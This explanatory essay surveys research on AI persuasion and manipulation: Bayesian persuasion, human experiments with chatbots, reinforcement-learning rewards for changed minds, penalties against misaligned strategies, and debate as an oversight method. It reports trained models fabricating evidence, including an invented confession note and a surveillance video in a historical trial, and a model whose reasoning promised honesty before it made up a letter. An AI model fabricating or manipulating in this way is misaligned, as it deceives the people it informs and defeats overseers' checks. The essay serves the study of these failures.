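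**A good argument for a false conclusion.** A speaker can reason well from the evidence she has and still reach a false conclusion, although her argument then isn't sound in the strict sense, which requires true premises and a conclusion that follows from them. El-Sayed and colleagues describe someone who persuades another person to feed a child a nutritious meal, when neither has any way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Under Noggle's 1996 account, the speaker isn't manipulating, since she wasn't trying to induce what she thought was a mistake. Under an account that considered only whether the listener's new belief was false, she would be, which seems wrong. This is reasoned persuasion with a bad result, and a trainer who wants to avoid such results has to check the conclusions as well as the methods.

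### The prosecutor's investigation

A persuader can also influence the listener by choosing how to gather evidence, before there is any evidence to hide. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who designs an investigation and must report its result honestly to a judge. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and knows exactly how he designed the investigation. She convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. With no investigation, she would acquit everyone, and with a perfect one she would convict 30%.

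The prosecutor does best with a test that always implicates guilty defendants and also implicates three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants:

- The test implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 70 × 3/7 = 30 innocent ones.
- It clears the other 40, who are all innocent.
- The probability that an implicated defendant is guilty is 30 ÷ 60 = 0.5, so the judge convicts all 60.

If the test implicated even one more innocent defendant, the probability would fall below 0.5 and she would acquit them all. The prosecutor gains because she convicts once the probability reaches 0.5. Clearing 40 people loses him no convictions, since she would have acquitted them anyway, and it raises her belief that the rest are guilty just enough for her to convict them.

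Each of her updates is correct. Her belief after the test averages 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as before it. When the defendant is innocent, her average belief in his guilt falls from 0.30 to 3/7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.21, but she still convicts three in seven innocent people.

One can argue that this is manipulation. The prosecutor chose a poor test over a better one because the poor one got him more convictions. The judge gave the right verdict for 70 defendants out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing evidence, so only the prosecutor benefited from the investigation. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe such a persuader as intending to manipulate the other party's action.

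One can also argue that the prosecutor isn't manipulating the judge. She knows what he wants and how often his test is wrong, and she reasons perfectly from what he tells her, so he hides nothing and exploits no bias. He is also a known advocate, so he falls under Breakey's exception. The investigation leaves her no better or worse off.

The second answer is better for the judge Kamenica and Gentzkow describe, because nothing deceives her or impairs her reasoning. Lauwers and Van Cayseele point out in *Who is afraid of Bayesian persuasion?* that the innocent defendants she convicts suffer instead. The example also assumes that she minds convicting the innocent no more than acquitting the guilty. Robertson shows that a prosecutor can still gain when a judge is far more averse to wrongful convictions, although the gain can be small. If she required a 0.9 probability of guilt to convict, the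 prosecutor's best test would win convictions in 33% of cases, compared with 30% from a perfect investigation.

Real listeners rarely know how a persuader gathered the evidence. Suppose the judge wrongly believed that the test implicated only one in seven innocent defendants. She would put the probability of guilt at 30 ÷ (30 + 10) = 0.75 when it was 0.5. A prosecutor who encouraged that belief would be manipulating her, even if he reported every result honestly. Someone talking to a chatbot is in a similar position, because he doesn't know which searches it ran or which results it ignored.

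The judge is also an ideal that real listeners fall well short of. A listener who reasoned as she does, and knew how the persuader chose its evidence, would on average move towards the truth or stay where he was, whichever side the persuader took. But in the experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o moved people about as far towards conspiracy theories as away from them, depending on which side it argued, so the movement can't have been towards the truth in both cases.

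### More claims than a listener can check

Listeners who have time to think can partly correct for selective evidence. They have less chance to do so when the evidence arrives very quickly, and this speed seems to be a large part of how current models persuade.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations. The first three measured belief shifts in points out of 100. In these, people discussed a British policy proposal by text with a human or a model, and the experimenters didn't tell them which. The experimenters instructed the models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade by providing information. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid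 preparation.

| Human persuaders | Number | Belief shift relative to control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from the second experiment alone, and the others pool all three. Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but it didn't produce a statistically detectable improvement. In the fourth experiment, the model raised more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers did. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the model increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7.

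The models wrote 294 words per reply and began replying in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). They changed length and speed together, so it is unclear from this result which mattered more.

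The restricted model also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in belief shift, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75%. The number of claims can't fully explain persuasion, though, because the coached debaters tied with a model that made 12 per conversation, and the reported gain from coaching implies that they made only four or five.

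A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and had six exchanges, so 37 claims means a new one about every 23 seconds. Someone who reads 240 words a minute would need about seven minutes to read the model's replies, which would leave about seven to write their own messages and decide what to believe.

Persuasion may still respect a listener's reasoning when it gives him information faster than he can check it. A good textbook also contains more claims than any student will check, and people don't generally call it manipulative. The listener in a chat can reread a message, question any claim in it, or end the conversation after the second exchange. Giving him less information so that he can check all of it could leave him worse informed.

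The textbook comparison works only if the source is reliable. Readers can trust a textbook because editors and other experts have checked it, but the accuracy of the models in these experiments varied widely. Whether listeners thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of the partner's information was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05), and inaccurate claims were associated with belief change about as strongly as accurate ones. By DeepMind's definition, rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands scrutiny, but much of the evidence in these experiments was probably never scrutinized.

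Whether persuading people with a large number of claims is manipulative depends on why it works. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations, which their data can't distinguish. Each claim may add a little support, or a long list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener. Either would be compatible with reasoned persuasion. But listeners may also treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without judging the arguments themselves. Exploiting this mental shortcut is manipulation by El-Sayed and colleagues' definition if it also makes the listener's decision worse.

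How long the effect lasts gives only a weak clue to whether the models reasoned with people or manipulated them. People who change their minds without much thought tend to change back sooner, so if the models had prompted less thought than the human persuaders, their effect would probably have faded faster. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The models had kept at least as large a share of their original effect, but most of both effects had gone.

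A persuader could keep the information and make it easier to examine by telling the listener which claims the conclusion depends on. For the flood barrier, these are how much a flood costs, how often floods happen, how much the barrier costs, and how much damage it would prevent. The listener can then check those four claims, or decide which one he doubts most. If the other 33 claims wouldn't change the conclusion, the persuader can offer them only if the listener asks.

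### Whether giving reasons can wrong someone

El-Sayed and colleagues report that medical ethics has traditionally treated rational persuasion as always permissible because it respects people's capacity to reason. Tsai (2014) disagrees in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, arguing that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when the speaker does it out of distrust in the listener's judgement, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a matter that is the listener's to decide. Suppose a woman tells her brother that she has decided to leave her job, and he immediately sets out the financial case against it. His figures may be right, but he is treating her as though she hadn't thought about money.

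*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a reply to Tsai, accepts that such persuasion can be wrong, but argues that it is wrong because it goes against the person's will. This would explain why the brother's advice becomes unobjectionable if his sister asks for it. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is so in the narrower sense of interfering in someone's inquiry for the sake of what he will come to believe. Galley (2026) argues in *The Ethics of Persuasion* that trying to change people's minds on moral questions by giving them reasons is an essential way of recognising that they can reason, so a speaker who never tried would also fail to respect them.

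Reasoned persuasion can be open to Tsai's objection without being manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that continuing to offer rational arguments after the other person has made clear that they are unwelcome is too much influence but not manipulation. The brother gives his sister figures she can examine and hides nothing, so he isn't manipulating her, though he may still owe her an apology.

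The reply based on the person's will is easier to apply to a language model than Tsai's own account, because it doesn't require deciding whether a model can distrust a person. People who open DebunkBot to discuss a conspiracy theory have agreed to an argument about it. Someone who asks a chatbot for train times to an anti-vaccine rally hasn't agreed to an argument about vaccines, however good the evidence is. The chatbot could offer to discuss vaccines and drop the subject if the person declines.

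## What a reward for changed minds teaches

A reward that depends only on how much the listener's beliefs change gives a model the same score for invented evidence as for sound evidence that is equally persuasive.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that several of the researchers below use, shows how this affects training. GRPO runs a group of conversations from the same starting point and compares each one's reward with the group's average. It then makes the persuader's words in the above-average conversations more likely and its words in the below-average ones less likely. Suppose four conversations about the flood barrier end like this:

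| What the persuader did | Belief shift | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated that the barrier is a good idea | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Compared the cost of the barrier with the cost of floods | 0.2 | 0 |
| Showed that the library could stay open | 0.2 | 0 |
| Cited an engineer's survey that doesn't exist | 0.4 | +0.2 |

Both honest arguments changed the listener's mind, but GRPO does not reinforce them because their rewards only matched the average. It reinforces the argument that cites an invented survey, just as it would have reinforced one that cited a real survey and had the same effect.

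### Rewarding the final opinion

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) define a reward for moving a listener toward support, whatever the true state of the world. The listener picks one of seven stances, scored from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The persuader's reward is the score of the listener's final stance minus the score of the stance he would have taken without the argument. Cheng and You describe their framework as one for truthful persuasion, but the reward doesn't require the persuader to be truthful.

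They trained Llama 3.2 3B on about 2,700 claims, mostly from debate websites and ChangeMyView, with Llama 3.1 8B as the listener. One version used PPO and another used GRPO. The table gives the average movement on the seven-point scale after three rounds.

| Listener | Before training | After PPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (training listener) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
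| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Training nearly doubled the effect on Llama, the first listener, but only to 0.38 of a point. As persuaders, Llama 3.3 70B moved the same listener by 0.44 and DeepSeek-R1 by 1.27. When the trained persuaders sent a single message instead of arguing for three rounds, they moved it by only 0.03. The choice of listener mattered more than the training, since even the untrained persuader moved Mistral further than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama.

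The improvement carried over to listeners not used in training, so the persuader can't have learned only the quirks of one model. But it may still have learned to make up evidence. When Cheng and You had a model label the tactics in the messages, evidence was among the most common, but the labels don't show whether that evidence was real.

### Rewarding each turn

A reward at the end of a conversation doesn't show which message persuaded the listener. ToMAP addresses this by having the listener give a rating after every turn. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces PROBE-RPO, which takes the rating from the probabilities inside the listener instead.

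Qwen3-14B plays the listener, a character with a hidden reason for resisting the proposal. He may feel that it threatens his identity, for example, or resent any kind of pressure. After each reply, a program copies the conversation and uses the copy to ask the model, still in character, three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader has understood what worries him, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether he feels more open to the proposal than before. The program subtracts the probability the model gives to "no" from the probability it gives to "yes". It then discards the copy, so neither party sees the questions when the conversation continues.

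Each answer falls between −1 and 1. If *B* is the average of the three, the reward for turn *t* is

(B_t − B_{t−1}) / 2

In one test conversation, a laboratory manager tries to persuade a senior scientist to replicate a result before publishing it. After the manager's second message, the three readings are −0.98, −1.00 and −0.96, an average of −0.98. The manager then proposes a 30-day plan with no forms and no committees, and the readings become 0.99, −0.64 and 1.00, an average of 0.45. The reward is half the increase in the average, or (0.45 + 0.98) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.72.

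PROBE-RPO combines these turn rewards with two others, so it doesn't reward outcomes alone. One depends on the listener's final decision and runs from +3 for full agreement to −3 for refusal. The other comes from a judge model, which reads the transcript and scores the persuader's strategy. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with different combinations of these rewards and tested each persuader on 120 new scenarios.

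| Persuader | Listener fully agreed |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 5.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no persuasion training | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, final decision only | 24.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, final decision and judge's score | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, turn rewards only | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, all three (PROBE-RPO) | 52.5% |

The turn rewards helped a great deal as a supplement but worked badly alone. When the researchers doubled their weight, the best result fell from 52.5% to 30.0%. Detailed plans of who would do what and when were the messages most closely associated with agreement, but they tended to earn the lowest turn rewards. Open questions about the listener's concerns earned the highest turn rewards but had no detectable association with agreement. A persuader that maximizes the turn rewards therefore makes the listener feel understood but doesn't get a decision.

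Asking open questions is the skill o3 lacked in the policy game, and the trained persuader asked one in about 80% of its first messages. Liu and colleagues say the model learned to ask first and argue later without explicit instruction. But the prompt told every persuader to "Diagnose first", and the judge's score rewarded such questions, so training may have taught the model to follow advice already in its prompt.

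None of the three questions concerns truth, and a listener who believes an invented study will answer yes to all of them. The listener's instructions add to the incentive to fabricate. The listener must keep a concern open until the persuader resolves it with sound reasoning, a change to the request or concrete evidence, and must not accept a promise to send something later. Many sensible people would do the same, but a persuader with no documents to consult can most easily meet a demand for concrete evidence by making some up. The researchers suggest also asking whether the listener feels pressured and lowering the reward if so, which could discourage bullying but not fabrication.

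### Prosecutors with a fixed record

In an open argument about policy, it is hard to tell which of a persuader's claims are fabricated. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by using trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Each of their 1,221 cases comes with a numbered list of evidence. The persuader plays the prosecutor and sees the list. The listener plays a juror who learns only what the prosecutor chooses to say. A claim counts as a fabrication if the prosecutor presents it as part of the record but it isn't in the list or the case description.

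The prosecutor speaks three times, and after each speech the juror states a probability of guilt. The reward is the belief shift plus a small bonus, r_f, for laying out the answer correctly:

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 r_f

A neutral juror starts at 0.5, while a stubborn juror starts at 0.1 and is told to discount weak or merely rhetorical points and hold out for overwhelming proof. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B for 100 steps of GRPO on 1,121 cases and tested them on the other 100.

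| Against the stubborn juror | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shift, 4B model | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Belief shift, 8B model | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Fabrications per trial | about 1 | more than 6 |

A belief shift of 0.86 from a starting point of 0.1 leaves the juror 96% sure of guilt on average, so no more than about 8% of the trials can have ended with the juror at 50% or below. The evidence was stronger in some cases than in others, so after training, the juror's belief can have depended little on the strength of the evidence. The prompt told the prosecutor to want to avoid wrongful convictions and asked it to be honest, but the reward did not take either instruction into account.

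One transcript shows how this happens. Two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. In its first speech, the trained 4B model, acting as prosecutor, mostly used real evidence: a constable had found the clothes under a bed, and the defendants had denied seeing the bag. The juror went to 0.45 and explained that there was no eyewitness and no confession. In its second speech, the model invented evidence to answer that objection. It cited a handwritten note reading "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." and a surveillance video from the pub, although the collection of trials ends in 1913.

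A listener who answers back therefore doesn't always keep a persuader honest. When he objects, he also asks for a particular piece of evidence, which the persuader can make up if he can't check the reply. The 4B model fabricated something in 73% of trials when it trained against the neutral juror and in nearly every trial when it trained against the stubborn juror.

These jurors were easier to deceive than they should have been. Their prompt told them that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so a juror who followed it had no reason to suspect the note. Fabrication would earn less reward with more suspicious listeners, so the figure of six per trial may not hold in other settings. But the habit did carry over to some extent, as the models also fabricated more when they sold houses and gave nutrition advice, two tasks they had never trained on.

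### Honest arguments paid too

Fabrication was one of 11 strategies that Wei and colleagues count as misaligned. Some distort the facts, as when a prosecutor presents a description of a man of similar build as a positive identification. Others are coercive, such as "belief coercion", which means telling the juror what probability to believe. The number of different misaligned strategies per trial rose by more than 25% during training.

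To find out which strategies the reward favours, they collected 8,800 trials argued by the untrained models and had another model record which of 42 strategies appeared in each. They then measured how strongly each strategy correlated with the juror's final belief. A prosecutor with a strong case will get more convictions whatever strategies it uses, which would distort the raw correlations. They therefore first subtracted the average for each case, and for each combination of model and prompt.

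Misrepresentation, belief coercion and fabrication had some of the strongest positive correlations with the juror's belief. Logical appeal and anchoring, which gives the juror an early point of reference, also correlated with higher belief, and both are on the list of acceptable strategies. So the reward favoured strategies that raised belief whether or not they were honest, and training increased whichever kind was easier to find.

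The figures are still only correlations, since a single trial can contain many strategies. They also don't explain why training favoured fabrication over logic when both were rewarded. One likely reason is that a fixed list of evidence supports only so many logical arguments, while a prosecutor can invent claims without limit. A stubborn juror may still be at 0.45 after the prosecutor has used every argument the evidence supports.

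### Did the models know they were fabricating?

Wei and colleagues call it deception when a model presents a claim it recognises as unsupported, and hallucination when it fails to recognise that the claim is unsupported. The juror hears the same false evidence in both cases, but the remedies differ, because a model that hallucinates might only need to learn to recognise its own fabrications.

They took 100 fabricated claims from each model at the start, middle and end of its training. They showed the model each claim with the evidence list and asked whether the claim was a true fact about the case. In one version, the model answered outside the trial. In the other, it first reread the conversation up to just before it made the claim, and then the judge interrupted with the question and required a truthful answer.

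- Claims from later in training were easier to recognise as false, so the fabrications were becoming more blatant.
- Models from later in training were worse at recognising any given set of false claims.
- Every model made more mistakes in the role of prosecutor than outside it.

Some of the fabrication therefore looks like deception and some like hallucination. But the answers given in role are harder to interpret, because a model that lies to the juror to win a conviction may also lie to the judge who interrupts. The test would count that lie as a failure to recognise the fabrication. A model has less reason to lie outside the trial, but the answers given there also got worse with training.

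### Four remedies

The simplest remedy is to tell the model the rules. Wei and colleagues wrote a prompt that defined all 42 strategies and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. They also tried fine-tuning each model before RL on 614 clean demonstrations, which are example prosecutions that use none of the forbidden strategies. The demonstrations came either from the model's own output or from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model.

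Both methods helped at first, but the effect wore off during training with the outcome-only reward. The models taught by GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat cleaner than the others. In one trial, a model with the full set of rules wrote in its private reasoning that it would make no false claims. It then presented a threatening letter dated 1 November 1849, which was not in the evidence. It placed the letter a week before an assault on 3 November, although the two dates are only two days apart.

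The second approach subtracts 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misaligned strategy that an auditing model finds in a trial. The table shows the changes in misaligned strategies per trial and in belief shift. The belief figures for the outcome-only reward follow from the shifts given earlier.

| Method | When measured | Misaligned strategies, 4B | Misaligned strategies, 8B | Belief shift, 4B | Belief shift, 8B |
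|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only reward | After 100 steps | over +25% | over +25% | +76% | +132% |
| Rules in the prompt | Before RL | −6.2% | −13.8% | | |
| Rules and the model's own clean examples | Before RL | −19.2% | −27.2% | | |
| Rules and GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples | Before RL | −45.1% | −16.4% | | |
| Rules and penalty | After 200 steps | −56.7% | −55.3% | +27.3% | +26.0% |
| Rules, GPT-5.4-mini's examples and penalty | After 200 steps | −72.1% | −60.5% | +31.0% | +48.5% |

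The penalty cut misaligned strategies by more than half, but it also removed most of the gain in persuasion. Adding GPT-5.4-mini's examples improved both results. Before RL, those examples had reduced the 8B model's misaligned strategies less than its own examples had, but they were more useful once the penalty applied. This suggests that they helped mainly by showing the model effective ways to argue honestly, which it had trouble finding itself. The best versions of both small models achieved about the same balance of persuasion and honesty as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

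The penalty mostly removed the coercive strategies, and the distorting ones, including fabrication, proved harder to reduce. The arithmetic of the reward may be partly responsible. Leaving out the formatting bonus, suppose honest evidence takes the stubborn juror to 0.5 and an invented confession takes it to 0.9:

- Reward for the honest prosecution: 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4
- Reward with the confession: 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.5

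The confession still increases the net reward, as does any fabrication that raises the juror's belief by more than 0.3. Because the penalty depends on the number of kinds of strategy used, six fabrications incur no more of it than one. A trainer could penalize each fabrication separately, since the auditing model already lists them. Wei and colleagues used those lists to count fabrications but not to set the penalty.

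A penalty also covers only the strategies on its list. After penalised training, the 4B model prosecuted the bag theft again, this time with real evidence, and the juror went from 0.10 to 0.35 and then to 0.82. But neither of its first two speeches mentioned the testimony of one defendant's wife, who said she had carried the bag into the front room herself. That might explain how the bag was moved, and a juror would want to know it. Omission isn't among the 11 penalised strategies. The list of 31 acceptable strategies includes time pressure and priming, and the researchers define priming as subtle and often unconscious. Either could count as manipulation if it bypasses the listener's reasoning.

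A model could also learn to fool the auditor. The researchers had people check the auditor's verdicts on 30 trials, including some by penalised models, and the people agreed with it 95% of the time. That is encouraging, but 30 trials is a small sample, and none of them came from the end of the 200 steps.

Finally, the researchers trained the models to recognise fabrications while keeping the outcome-only reward. The training examples included real evidence, paraphrases of it, fabricated claims, and real evidence with one detail changed. The altered evidence kept the models from using length to spot fabrications, since fabricated claims tended to be much shorter than real evidence. The models became nearly perfect at recognising fabrications but used almost as many misaligned strategies as before. The penalty reduced misaligned strategies without making the models much better at recognising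 fabrications. Failure to recognise false evidence therefore can't have been the main problem, since the outcome-only reward still gave models an incentive to use evidence they could identify as false.

### The same trade-off with people

Human evaluators had rewarded this kind of behaviour before simulated jurors did. Wen and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that training on human approval taught models to convince evaluators that wrong answers were correct, although persuasion wasn't the goal of the training.

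Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, then studied deliberate persuasion on a far larger scale. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers tried two ways of training the models to be more persuasive. Fine-tuning open models on the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from the first experiment made no detectable difference.

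In the second, they used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This selects for belief shift much as RL does, but it isn't RL because the persuader's weights don't change. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points out of 100 to the effect of the open models and about 0.6 to that of the commercial ones, whose candidate replies may have been too similar to offer much choice. Llama 3.1 8B went from about 6 points to 9, matching a far larger version of GPT-4o.

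The prompt also affected how persuasive the model was. A prompt telling it to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, while one telling it only to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3. A prompt to use moral reframing moved them even less. Giving the model information about the listener added 0.4 points on average, and no more than one point with any of the three methods the researchers used.

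The best training method raised persuasion by as much as 51%, and the best prompt by 27%. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less accurate. The listeners were people, so a gullible simulated juror can't explain this result. But it doesn't show that the false claims were what persuaded them. Accuracy may have fallen because a model that has to supply more facts runs out of well-supported ones and starts to guess. The reward model led the open models to make only about one extra claim per conversation. At the average rate of 0.3 points per claim, the extra claim accounts for roughly a seventh of the 2.3-point gain. The rest must have come from which claims the persuader made and how it made them, and a reward for belief shift doesn't restrict either one.

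### Rewarding the argument

A trainer can also reward features of the argument without involving a listener. Betz does this in *Argunauts Training Phase III* (2025), which describes a project to teach models to analyse arguments. A model reads a text and rewrites its reasoning as numbered premises and a conclusion, then translates each statement into a logical formula. A program checks whether the formulas are well formed, whether any premise is logically irrelevant, and whether the conclusion follows deductively, meaning that it can't be false if all the premises are true.

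This reward doesn't depend on anyone finding the argument convincing, so the model can't raise it by flattering or deceiving a listener. The model might still exploit the program, for example by writing a trivially valid argument that has nothing to do with the text. Betz names reward hacking as a risk, so he gives the model combined tasks in which it must also mark the relevant passages in the text, and the program checks that they match the premises.

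Betz's models analyse other people's arguments rather than persuade anyone, but a trainer could apply the same checks to a persuader's arguments. The checks would catch a missing step in the reasoning but miss many other flaws. A numbered list of premises would also make it easier to compare each one with the evidence.

An argument can be valid even if its premises are false, so "The last flood cost £50 million" can appear in a valid argument whatever the flood really cost. The note in the bag theft also supports a valid argument for guilt.

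**Premises that make any argument valid.** Any argument becomes valid if the speaker adds the premise "if all this is true, then the conclusion is true". One of Betz's examples, about American election spending, needs such a premise to connect the growing power of certain donors to its conclusion. In an analysis, adding the premise is useful because it shows what the writer took for granted. A persuader could add one to pass the check while begging the question.

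If a model translates both "saves taxpayers money" and "saves householders money" as "saves money", the program receives the same formula for both and approves the inference despite the shift in meaning.

Some sound arguments aren't deductive. The cost of past floods is good evidence of the cost of future ones, but not a guarantee. A reward for validity alone would push the persuader to drop this reasoning, or to add the false premise that future floods always cost the same as past ones.

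The program checks only the statements it receives, so it can miss omissions. If the persuader never mentions that the town would have to close its library, its argument can pass every check, and the listener will hear about the closure only if someone else brings it up.

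## Training against an opponent who answers

A program that checks an argument's logic won't point out a relevant fact the argument omits, but an opponent might. Training a model through debate can therefore discourage errors and omissions that an opponent could expose.

### The argument for debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models by having them debate each other. Two copies of a model see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A person then judges which copy gave the most true and useful information, and one copy wins whatever the other loses. The models learn by self-play, competing against copies of themselves, as the programs that mastered Go did.

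The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The claim needs four premises:

1. An argument for a false answer contains a flaw that the opponent can find.
2. The opponent can show the judge the flaw before the debate ends.
3. The judge recognises the flaw once he sees it.
4. The judge does not fall for an invented flaw in a true answer.

If all four hold, false answers lose and true ones survive, so a model trained to win learns to give true answers.

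Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. In a small version of their example, Alice claims that there are 170 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. The judge has time to test whether one number is prime, but not a thousand. Alice therefore has to say how many of her primes are in each half of the range. If she correctly puts 95 in the lower half, she has to claim 75 in the upper half, where there are 73. Her opponent, Bob, points to the upper half, and she divides it in the same way. At most nine divisions after the first, they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. If Alice had told the truth, Bob could not have found a half with a wrong count.

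Debates about ordinary questions can work similarly. Alice recommends Alaska for the judge's holiday, and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge doesn't have to hear everything about both places, but if he had stopped listening before Bob's last reply, he would have ruled out Bali for a bad reason.

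In theory, debate greatly extends what a weak judge can decide. A judge who can only make quick checks can verify answers to problems that have short proofs, the class called NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy, since no real debater plays perfectly.

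Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits and a small neural network as the judge, which saw only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing them, the honest player won on 88.9% of images if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and on 74.4% if it could change its answer. So holding debaters to what they have said helps a good deal. Neither player could lie about a pixel, so the experiment tested misleading selections of true evidence but not fabrication.

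### Objections to the premises

The judge may not recognise a flaw when he sees it. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, whether or not the logic is sound. Irving and colleagues add that Bob's refutation may use a premise that both debaters accept and the judge rejects. Like any other persuader, Bob then has to find accepted premises before he can correct anyone. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raises the related questions of whether telling the truth is still easier than lying when statements are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

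A flaw can also be hard to show because a debate follows one line of argument, while many conclusions depend on weighing several pieces of weak evidence together. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. This works when the considerations can be added together, like the costs and savings of the flood barrier, but the researchers are less sure that it works in general.

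The fourth premise requires Alice to defeat a false objection. She can reply to Bob in the original game, but a shorter debate may end with his objection, leaving it unrefuted even if it is false.

### Flaws that nobody can find

The first premise fails when a debater breaks an easy question into subclaims so hard that neither side can tell which one is false, even if both know there is a mistake somewhere. In the prime example, Bob would know that 170 was wrong but couldn't say which half contained the error. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) notes that it arose naturally in her experiments.

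Suppose Alice gives a 100-step argument for a false conclusion. One step is wrong, and neither debater knows which. If Bob has to pick one step to challenge, he has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the error. He would also fail against an honest Alice whose steps were all correct, so when Bob fails, the judge can't tell which case it is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a debate in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

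- Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
- Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
- Alice picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

If Alice can't point to a mistake in Bob's probabilities, her obfuscated argument fails. In the 100-step example, Bob can give every step a probability of 99%. If the judge treats the steps as independent, the conclusion has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Alice could pick a step at random and say that Bob's figure is too low, but she would be wrong one time in 100, which matches his figure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always produce probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, using little more computation than she does.

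The method also rejects some correct arguments. Suppose all 100 steps are true and Alice can prove any one of them. She can show that Bob should have said 100% for that step instead of 99%, but the conclusion still looks unlikely. To be sure of winning with a true claim, Alice needs a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. A programmer's case that her code works is stable if it relies on many tests, none of which has to settle the matter alone. An honest prover can lose with an unstable argument, but instability doesn't help a dishonest prover win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable to distrust an argument that fails unless a hundred rough judgements are all exactly right.

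An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three of its authors found the error, and the July 2026 revision corrects it. The theorem also describes players at equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing strategy, and training may not get them there. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou implemented a version of the protocol with RL and language models, and studied how its incentives go wrong even when the rewards follow the theory's assumptions.

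### Early results

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about short stories that the judges couldn't read. They found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. They selected persuasive arguments from existing models rather than training new models.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, did train the debaters, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a similar set of stories. One copy defended the right answer to a question and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. The judge saw only the parts of the story they quoted. The reward for a speech was how confident the judge would be in that side at the end of the debate. Debate training made the judge four percentage points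 more accurate. When the researchers trained the model as a consultant, with no opponent, it became more persuasive but the judge's accuracy did not similarly improve.

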